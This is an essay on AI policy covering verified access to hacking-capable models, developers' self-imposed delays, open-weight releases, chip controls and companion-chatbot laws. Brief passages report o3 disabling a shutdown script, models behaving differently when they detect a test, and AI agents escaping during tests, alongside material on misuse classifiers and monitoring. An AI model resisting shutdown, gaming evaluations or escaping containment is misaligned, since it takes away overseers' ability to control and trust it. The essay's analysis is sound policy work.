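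Australia's regulator, eSafety, also has a difficult case to prove. To win a penalty in court, it must show that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which means examining what else the company could have done, how well that would have worked and what it would have cost. eSafety was investigating five platforms by March, and investigations remained open in December. Meanwhile, Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project, challenged the law in Australia's highest court. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports the campaigners' argument that the law violates young people's freedom of political communication.

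### The case for a leaky ban

Supporters of the Australian rule don't accept that a ban has failed if most people can get round it. The government compares it to a minimum drinking age, as iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports. Plenty of teenagers drink, but few people conclude that shops should be free to sell them alcohol. MLex (2026) reports a similar defence from Julie Inman Grant, the head of eSafety, who says the aim is long-term cultural change and points out that the number of under-16s with accounts fell by 20%. (That is the same fall from 52.4% to 42.1%, expressed as a share of the original figure.)

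Attitudes did change faster than behaviour. The survey asked families about several beliefs before the ban and again three months later:

| Belief | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children who say most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say kids without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who say accounts are common among their child's peers | 73.4% | 60.0% |
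| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |

This matters if social media is a collective trap. When fewer children believe that everyone else is online, each of them loses less by staying off, so a small initial drop could lead to a larger one. The rule also gives parents who want to say no a reason they can cite. About two thirds of parents supported it both before it began and three months later.

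The drop may also be too small to start that process. After three months, compliance in Australia was far below the two-thirds that teenagers surveyed by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues wanted from their peers. Children could also learn from a weak ban that age rules are easy to ignore. The three-month survey found little change in children's wellbeing, but so many were still on social media that it could hardly have shown whether leaving helps.

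A ban that only some people obey is easiest to defend when harm grows with ordinary use. If companion chatbots make some teenagers lonelier, an age limit that keeps a fifth of them away could prevent roughly a fifth of that harm, or more if those who leave make it easier for their friends to leave too. Such a ban would do much less against rare misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack would spend ten minutes setting up a VPN or downloading another model, and some of the people it stopped would be defending against such attacks.

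## Can a dangerous capability be kept to verified users?

A dangerous capability can be kept to verified users for a few months. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests from the public and still answer them for people it has checked. This works until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their models' strongest hacking skills this way, and both expect others to catch up soon.

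Verified access lets a developer treat customers differently, while a tax or a ban treats them all alike. A developer that checks identities and monitors how people use the model has at least some chance of finding an attacker among its customers.

### Cold medicine behind the counter

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and the main ingredient of home-made methamphetamine. Oklahoma moved it behind the pharmacy counter in 2004, other states followed, and a federal law signed in 2006 did the same nationally. Buyers must show photo identification and sign a log, and they can buy at most 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. An adult taking the maximum dose of 240 milligrams a day would use 7.2 grams in 30 days, so the limit rarely affects people buying only for themselves.

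*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) separates the effect of sales limits from national trends by comparing states that adopted them at different times. The limits cut the number of drug labs in a state by 36%, but the study found no evidence that people used less methamphetamine. The likely explanation is that big labs, mostly in Mexico, already supplied much of the market and didn't depend on American pharmacies.

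Having fewer labs was still a gain, because home labs burn down houses and poison the children living in them. In exchange, patients faced some inconvenience and, in many cases, got worse medicine. Manufacturers filled the open shelves with products based on phenylephrine, and in 2023 a panel advising the Food and Drug Administration concluded unanimously that phenylephrine doesn't relieve congestion when taken by mouth.

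The law could rely on a quantity limit because making methamphetamine takes more pseudoephedrine than treating a cold, though producers responded by recruiting people to buy a box each. The amount someone uses an AI model doesn't separate attackers from defenders in this way. An attacker may need only one security flaw, while a hospital's security team wants to find them all, so the attacker could easily use the model less. A developer therefore has to ask who the customer is and what the work is for.

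### How a developer restricts a capability

Keeping a dangerous capability to verified users starts with testing the model for it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic said its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within weeks. According to Red Hot Cyber, the model produced working attack code on the first attempt 72% of the time, compared with 0% for an earlier Claude Opus model. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of putting it on general sale.

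The developer then has to filter the capability out of the product it sells to everyone. It uses classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and answers and block them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, available only to vetted users, and Fable 5.2, available for anyone to buy, are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Most customers lose little from this restriction. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Security staff lose much more. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the public models' safeguards block most cybersecurity work.

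Filters also have to cover ordinary models. With its safeguards off, the general-purpose Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. A rule that listed dangerous models by name would soon be out of date.

Next the developer checks applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
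|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

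Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their business registration number and attest to their own security. Red Team applicants must also carry out background checks on staff and offer evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or past test reports.

Even a good check will admit some attackers and reject some honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of them are attackers, and the check catches 90% of attackers while wrongly rejecting 5% of honest applicants. It admits two attackers and rejects 499 honest applicants, or about 28 for every attacker it stops. A stricter check would admit fewer attackers but reject more honest applicants.

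This is why the developer keeps monitoring use after it grants access. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention by default for Mythos models, and its staff can review activity that its automated systems flag. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level of access. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

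An attacker who can't pass the check may try to steal an account from someone who has. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to sign in with a physical security key, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Yubico sells such keys, so it has a commercial interest in the requirement.

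OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the programme as a way to get stronger tools to defenders while improving the safeguards for everyone else. On November 5, the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). Applicants must already belong to OpenAI's highest access tier, Daybreak Red, and get separate approval for this model, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*.

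The caution is understandable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-6 Cyber wrote working attacks for 948 Linux flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that helped find the PHP flaws, wrote 166 with the same tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability "Critical" on an internal danger scale, one step above its predecessor's rating.

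Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block work they have permission to do. It also says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Developers with no interest in hacking can also set off the filters on the public models while trying to write secure code.

Anthropic has a middle option for companies that only want to check their own software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on the restricted model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that the product shows customers the flaws and suggested patches but refuses to carry out an attack, such as stealing data. This excludes far fewer people than a licence would. But a list of flaws is useful to attackers too, and much of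 any company's software is open-source code that thousands of other companies also run.

### Limits that a company sets for itself

Verified access restrains only customers. A developer's own staff can still use the unfiltered model, and harm can occur during that use, before release. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures aimed partly at this problem. He calls them voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

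Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring. It kept selling the models that were already on the market.

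Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company will wait longer if its work on security and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) isn't ready. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and that smaller-scale research continues.

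For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow a loop in which each AI system helps build a better one.

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project disagrees. Its model's median estimate is that the training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This estimate would mean that continuing research recovers more than 90% of the six weeks, whereas Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)". Amodei and the forecasters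 may be measuring different things, since Anthropic's next model could arrive weeks late without dangerous capabilities arriving much later across the industry.

The 14-day wait matters more in these forecasts because it would apply to each new frontier model, while the training delay happens once. The table gives median estimates for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from the AI Futures Project and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

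| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's model, so their figures aren't independent confirmation. The estimates also assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout the years of fastest progress. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

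Critics who want development to stop think this is far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the edge of a canyon. But delay is only part of the purpose. If 100 extra people spend the six weeks making the model harder to steal, the next model may be safer even if it arrives at nearly the same time.

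Amodei recommends that a law set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. The gap probably reflects competition. A company that waits two months alone could lose most of a lead of a few months, but if every company has to wait, none falls behind. A voluntary limit also lasts only as long as the company wants, and Anthropic alone will judge in January whether its safety work is good enough to resume. A law can bind companies that would never volunteer, and punish those that break it.

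Legal limits can be clumsier, though. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suddenly suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Red Hot Cyber reports. Vetted defenders lost access along with everyone else. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the US government pulled the company's best models off the market for twenty days before restricting OpenAI's as well. Anthropic later announced that the government had lifted export controls on Mythos 5, and restored the model to a set of American organisations.

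### Models that anyone can download

None of these checks works on an open-weight model, and anyone with the right skills can retrain a copy to stop refusing requests. A verified-access scheme therefore protects the public only while the restricted model is much more capable than the best one people can download.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models, which include most of the best open-weight ones, had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months. Both figures measure general ability, and the lag in hacking skill could be shorter or longer.

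Events since then fit that range. On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which came close to the performance of American frontier models at a lower cost, according to Quartz (2026). Four days earlier, British and American government testers had warned that the model had significant hacking capabilities, Forkast reports. The warning came less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though it doesn't show that the two models were equally capable.

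Western companies publish the weights of strong models too. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as *The Next Web* reported, and Amazon released Ergo on December 1. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

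The companies running verified access don't expect it to keep dangerous hacking ability restricted for long. OpenAI says in its cybersecurity action plan that frontier hacking ability is unlikely to stay with a few American developers. In June, Anthropic said that cheap, fast models with powerful hacking skills were "around the corner", according to IDM. Restricting the best models mainly gives defenders a head start.

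Defenders have used the time to find many flaws. Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. Fixing them is much slower. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that VulnCheck had checked Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% were marked as fixed, though the ledger may be slow to record repairs. Anthropic (2026) concedes that the project has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

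A lag of three to seven months is therefore valuable for the most important software, if its maintainers have the staff to write and test patches. For the rest, the lag may end before most of the known flaws are fixed. Defenders already have more reports than they can handle, so paying for repairs would probably help them more now than another month of restricted access.

A government could also forbid developers from publishing weights that carry a dangerous capability. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, and Google and OpenAI later added their names. Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei denied ever seeking a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", Quartz reports. An American rule could stop Amazon, but it wouldn't directly bind Moonshot.

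### Chips, one step earlier

The United States has some control over the chips Moonshot trains on. American export controls already limited sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

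This controls training, before there are any weights to download. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to those data centres. If the best open-weight models then fell further behind, vetted defenders would get a longer head start. Nobody can measure the effect yet, and the forecast comes from people close to a company with an interest in the outcome.

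Methamphetamine gives some reason to expect that restricting a few big suppliers does more than restricting individual buyers. In 1995, federal agents shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the ingredients for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price tripled, purity fell from 90% to 20%, and hospital admissions related to amphetamines dropped by half. The limits on pharmacy purchases had no comparable effect on drug use. But producers found other sources, and the price returned to normal within four months. Purity and admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months.

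Advanced chips are much harder to replace than chemicals, so the effect of the chip rule could last longer. But the rule targets Chinese companies rather than a capability, so it doesn't cover Mistral or Amazon. It also can't recall Kimi K3, which people can keep running and adapting.

### The costs of having a gatekeeper

Users with verified access give up some privacy. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), security specialists who join Anthropic's programme accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters. Their requests can contain details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so 30 days of stored conversations would be valuable to attackers. Anthropic already exempts some customers from retention, and it plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control, which would reduce the risk.

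Independent researchers can get only the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without the usual credentials can apply for the second level if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can produce a recent report or client reference. Access also depends on location. Glasswing's expansion reached organisations in more than fifteen countries, which leaves out most of the world, and OpenAI has tightened access for places it considers high-risk.

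Anthropic chose Glasswing's members based on how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people quickly, but a town's water company would not have come first, even though it might need the help more.

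The gatekeeper also gains power over other businesses. Fortune reported that shares in several security companies fell by 5 to 11% after news of Mythos leaked, because investors feared that AI would replace their products. Anthropic sells a security product of its own, and some of those companies may now need its permission to use the technology that threatens them. A company that wants to offer customers a security product built on this access needs separate approval for each one, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

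In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) similarly complains that Amodei's wider campaign to slow the frontier protects Anthropic from competition. The commercial interest is real, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Anthropic has also given up some sales by delaying releases.

Legislators, not pharmacists, limit how much pseudoephedrine a customer may buy, and the limit applies in every shop. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can keep using its public models and reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. A government could leave screening to developers and still require published criteria, deadlines for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company. That would make the system fairer to honest applicants, though publishing the criteria in too much detail would also help attackers pretend to meet them.

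## Can design rules make a popular AI product safer?

Design rules can make a popular AI product safer if users lose little, inspectors can test for compliance, and people can't easily switch to something the rule doesn't cover. Most car safety standards meet these conditions. But in 1974 Congress repealed a rule that kept cars from starting until people in the front seats buckled up. And after a painkiller was redesigned in 2010 to prevent abuse, many of its users switched to heroin. American states are now writing design rules for companion chatbots. The strictest take effect in 2027, so nobody knows yet whether they help.

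A design mandate leaves the product on sale and puts the burden on the company that makes it. A driver doesn't need to understand brakes to benefit from a brake standard, and the regulator deals with a few manufacturers instead of millions of drivers. A mandate also helps a company that wants to make its product safer but fears losing customers to less careful rivals, because the rivals have to change too. The main drawback is that everybody gets the altered product, including people who were happy with the old one.

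### What a rule can require

| Requirement | How a regulator could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | Send thousands of them and count the answers | Rare failures, and wordings nobody tried |
| Telling users they are talking to AI | Open the product and look | Whether users take it in |
| Breaks and time limits | Run a test account against a clock | Second accounts and rival products |
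| Logging what an AI agent does | Have the agent do known things, then ask for the records | Use of downloaded copies |
| A stop control | Interrupt long tasks at random moments | Tasks running on somebody else's computers |

Refusals are hard to test because failures can be rare and the possible requests are endless. Suppose an inspector sends a chatbot 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and it refuses them all. A chatbot that answers 0.3% of such requests would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so the inspector can't confidently rule out a failure rate just under 0.3%. At that rate, a service that received a million such requests a day would answer nearly 3,000 of them.

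Products can behave differently during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner until it ended, a practice American regulators exposed in 2015. A language model can detect signs that a conversation is a test even if nobody built it to cheat, so inspectors would also need to check how it behaves in real use.

Some rules are easy to check but achieve little. In a 2014 study of an online slot-machine site, Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths found that fewer than 1% of players stopped when a message interrupted them after 1,000 consecutive plays, though this was about nine times as many as stopped at that point without a message.

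A stop control is more dependable if it doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. Palisade Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, since superseded, disabled a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs even when told to allow the shutdown. It is easier for an inspector to confirm that an operator can cut off a model's computing power than to confirm that the model will always obey.

### Companion chatbots in California

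A 2025 survey by the campaign group Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). A third used chatbots for social interaction or emotional support. Several families have sued AI companies over the suicides of children and young adults. Lawmakers have responded quickly, though most of the rules are too new to judge.

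| Rule | Main requirement for minors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | AI disclosure and break reminders | In force since January 1, 2026, but a later law replaces its rules for minors |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Time limits, memory off by default, risk assessments and audits | Signed September 10; most duties begin July 1, 2027 |
| New York's S 9051-B | None of twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature | Signed October 28; begins January 1, 2027 |
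| GUARD Act (federal) | Age checks and restrictions on companions | Through a Senate committee, not law |
| KIDS Act (federal) | AI disclosure | Through the House, not law |
| Character.AI's own policy | No open-ended chat | In place since November 2025 |

California's first law, set out in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars companion services from operating without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. It also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for users the company knows are minors. A company that never asks users' ages may not know which ones are minors. Three hours is also very late for a reminder, since even the heaviest user in the OpenAI trial described earlier averaged only 28 minutes a day.

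Nobody can yet say whether SB 243 has prevented any harm. Until July 2027, companies don't have to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they refer users to crisis services. That number could rise because companies got better at noticing distress or because more people were distressed.

California named its second law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting advice from ChatGPT, CalMatters reports. The text published by CalMatters (2026) limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Push notifications are off by default, and so is the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot and take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming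 to have emotions, simulating romantic interest or discouraging breaks.

The time limits are easy to test, but the two-hour limit covers only the chatbots one company controls, so a child with accounts at two companies can get four hours. Independent auditors will check the other rules, but the first audits aren't due until 2029. The law also seems to remove SB 243's rules for minors in January 2027, six months before most of the replacements begin.

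The law lets companies either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. A company that chose the second option would also have to cut adults off after two hours a day, unless it knew they were adults. Few will want to do that, so in practice the law pushes companies to check ages. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that, for apps, companies can mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. For chatbots in a web browser, draft regulations would accept a face scan or an identity document but not a user's stated age. A design rule that applies only to children therefore needs an access restriction to work, and weak age checks would undermine it as they have undermined Australia's social media ban.

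OpenAI supports Adam's Law. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies have also sought wording that would exempt some of their main products from such laws.

### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York's legislature passed its bill on AI companion chatbots by 137 to 0 and 60 to 0, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) forbids companies to offer twelve kinds of feature to anyone under 18, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. These include outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human or has feelings, outputs implying a personal relationship, and flattery. Despite the Tech Times headline, the law doesn't ban companion apps outright, but they would have little left to sell without these features, so the effect may be close to a ban.

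General-purpose chatbots seem to be covered too. The law exempts research and technical assistants only if they can't respond on other topics, and ChatGPT and its rivals can. A teenager using one for homework would get a version that offered no personal opinions and never posed as a teacher. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected to an earlier version of the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, saying it would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. That seems exaggerated, since a chatbot can explain algebra without flattering the student, but companies may decide that blocking minors is simpler than redesigning the product for them.

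Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, "good question" could count as flattery. California restricts praise only when it is excessive for the context, and calls for reasonable measures to prevent it. New York's ban has no such qualification, although no developer can guarantee that a language model will never produce a forbidden sentence. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't say whether a violation means a user, a conversation or a single reply, so much will depend on how the attorney general enforces it.

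New York and California also treat a chatbot's memory differently. New York forbids a chatbot to use anything a minor said about their health in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. This would stop a company from exploiting a confession to keep a child talking, but it could also stop the chatbot from considering what a suicidal teenager told it the day before. California lets companies use information needed for the child's safety, while New York's text has no such exception.

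The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to its text, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes a news report giving June 1 instead. The closest thing to evidence on its likely effects is the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmer chatbots made adults somewhat more attached but had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health. Colder chatbots might therefore reduce dependence in a minority of users without improving the average user's wellbeing, though teenagers could respond differently.

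### Congress and Character.AI

The GUARD Act would require age checks and restrict AI companions that simulate relationships with minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but as of June the full Senate had not voted on it. The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 that month, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package* (2026). Its main chatbot rule only requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

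In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Law360 expected them to clash with the House package (*Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two chambers disagree over whether companies should have a legal duty of care towards children, and over state laws. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would override state AI laws, which could undo some of what California and New York have just passed.

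Character.AI acted before most legislators did. On October 29, 2025, the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month. Bereaved families were already suing the company. It kept other features for teenagers, such as making videos and stories, and began checking ages. Its chief executive said minors made up less than 10% of its users, so it lost much less than a service built around teenagers would have. It isn't known how many of those teenagers stopped using AI companions and how many moved to another app or lied about their age.

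### ITIF's objections

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, accepts that recent child suicides show a need for regulation. But its paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that lawmakers are copying rules that already failed on social media. ITIF opposes age checks for all users, bans for all minors, and legal time limits. It also thinks lawmakers are scapegoating sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. It instead favors parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, and an optional setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's.

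The objection to universal age checks is serious because millions of adults would have to prove their age to protect a much smaller number of children. New York reduces the intrusion by requiring companies to offer an alternative to government identification and to delete the data immediately. ITIF's optional setting would be even less intrusive, but it would not protect children whose parents never turn it on, who may need protection most.

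ITIF's objection to time limits is weaker, at least in California, where a parent can change them. The small average effects in trials give some support to its doubts about chatbot "addiction", but a rule can still be worthwhile for the minority of users who become dependent. ITIF also warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a confusing patchwork of laws. Companies may respond by applying the strictest state's rules nationwide, as Tech Times expects. That would be simpler for them, but New York's rules would then determine how chatbots talk to teenagers in Texas.

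### The EU's rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to powerful general-purpose models. It tells developers to find and reduce the dangers themselves, without specifying how a model must behave. All developers of such models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add less compute-hungry models to the list. Developers of these models must also:

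- test them, including by simulating attacks
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the models against theft

These duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

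Leaving the method to developers lets them respond to dangers that legislators didn't foresee, such as a sudden jump in a model's hacking ability. But a requirement to "reduce systemic risk" is much harder to test than a two-hour limit, and developers know far more about their models than inspectors do.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped during tests, as in the Hugging Face breach. The investigations may soon show how far the Commission's powers extend, because some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. If the lawyers are right, Europe's design rules would largely not apply to harm that occurs before release.

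Companies can also write rules for themselves. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Its models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. At the time, Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training, but it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Like Anthropic's limits on itself, the code would bind Microsoft only as long as the company chose, but the promise to accept shutdown is specific enough for outsiders to test.

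### The car that wouldn't start

In the early 1970s most Americans didn't wear seat belts, so federal regulators required most 1974-model cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. In roadside counts published in 1975, Leon Robertson found that about 59% of drivers in these cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only a buzzer and a light.

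By that measure the interlock was a great success, but drivers hated it. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, and many people disabled the device. In October 1974, about a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress abolished the requirement. It also barred regulators from requiring any warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds.

Later rules were less intrusive, requiring features that don't interrupt an ordinary trip. Airbags became compulsory in new cars in the late 1990s, and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, in the 2012 model year. Seat belt use rose because states began fining people for not buckling up, and about nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear one. Charles Kahane of the federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved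 about 613,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts.

A chatbot that cuts a teenager off mid-conversation is more like the interlock than the airbag. California reduces the risk of a backlash by letting parents change the limit and applying it to minors, who can't vote. A similar cut-off for adults at work would probably not last long.

### A safer pill and a more dangerous substitute

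OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose over about twelve hours. People who misused it crushed the original pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with pills that were much harder to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pills as directed lost almost nothing, and a laboratory could easily verify the change.

Misuse of OxyContin fell sharply. Cicero and Ellis (2012) surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence and found that the share naming OxyContin as their main drug had dropped from 35.6% to 12.8% in 21 months. But heroin was cheap and widely available. Alpert, Powell and Pacula found in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018) that heroin deaths then grew fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. They estimated that the new pill could explain up to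 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, using the timing of the change and local access to heroin. Heroin deaths began climbing the month after the reformulation and eventually quadrupled. A heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented, so the combined death rate didn't fall. In a 2021 follow-up, Powell and Pacula found that overdose deaths grew faster for years afterwards in the states where misuse had been most common before the reformulation, although the harder-to-abuse pill may have kept some people from ever starting.

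### When a design rule works

A simple calculation shows how much substitution a rule can survive. Suppose it removes a share *r* of the harm from each use of a product, a share *s* of use moves to a substitute, and each use of the substitute does *k* times as much harm as the original product did. Total harm, compared with before the rule, is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) + *sk*

If the substitute is at least as harmful as the original (*k* ≥ 1), the rule reduces harm only when *s* is less than *r* / (*r* + *k* − 1). For example, a rule that halves the harm from each use increases total harm if more than a third of use moves to a substitute twice as harmful, or more than a ninth moves to one five times as harmful.

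This calculation treats all users as equally dangerous. When misuse is rare, the harm depends on the share of attackers who leave, and attackers have the most reason to leave. Those who leave a flaw-finding model can switch to an open-weight model. Unlike heroin, this substitute is for now usually weaker than the product it replaces, so required refusals would still reduce harm until open-weight models catch up.

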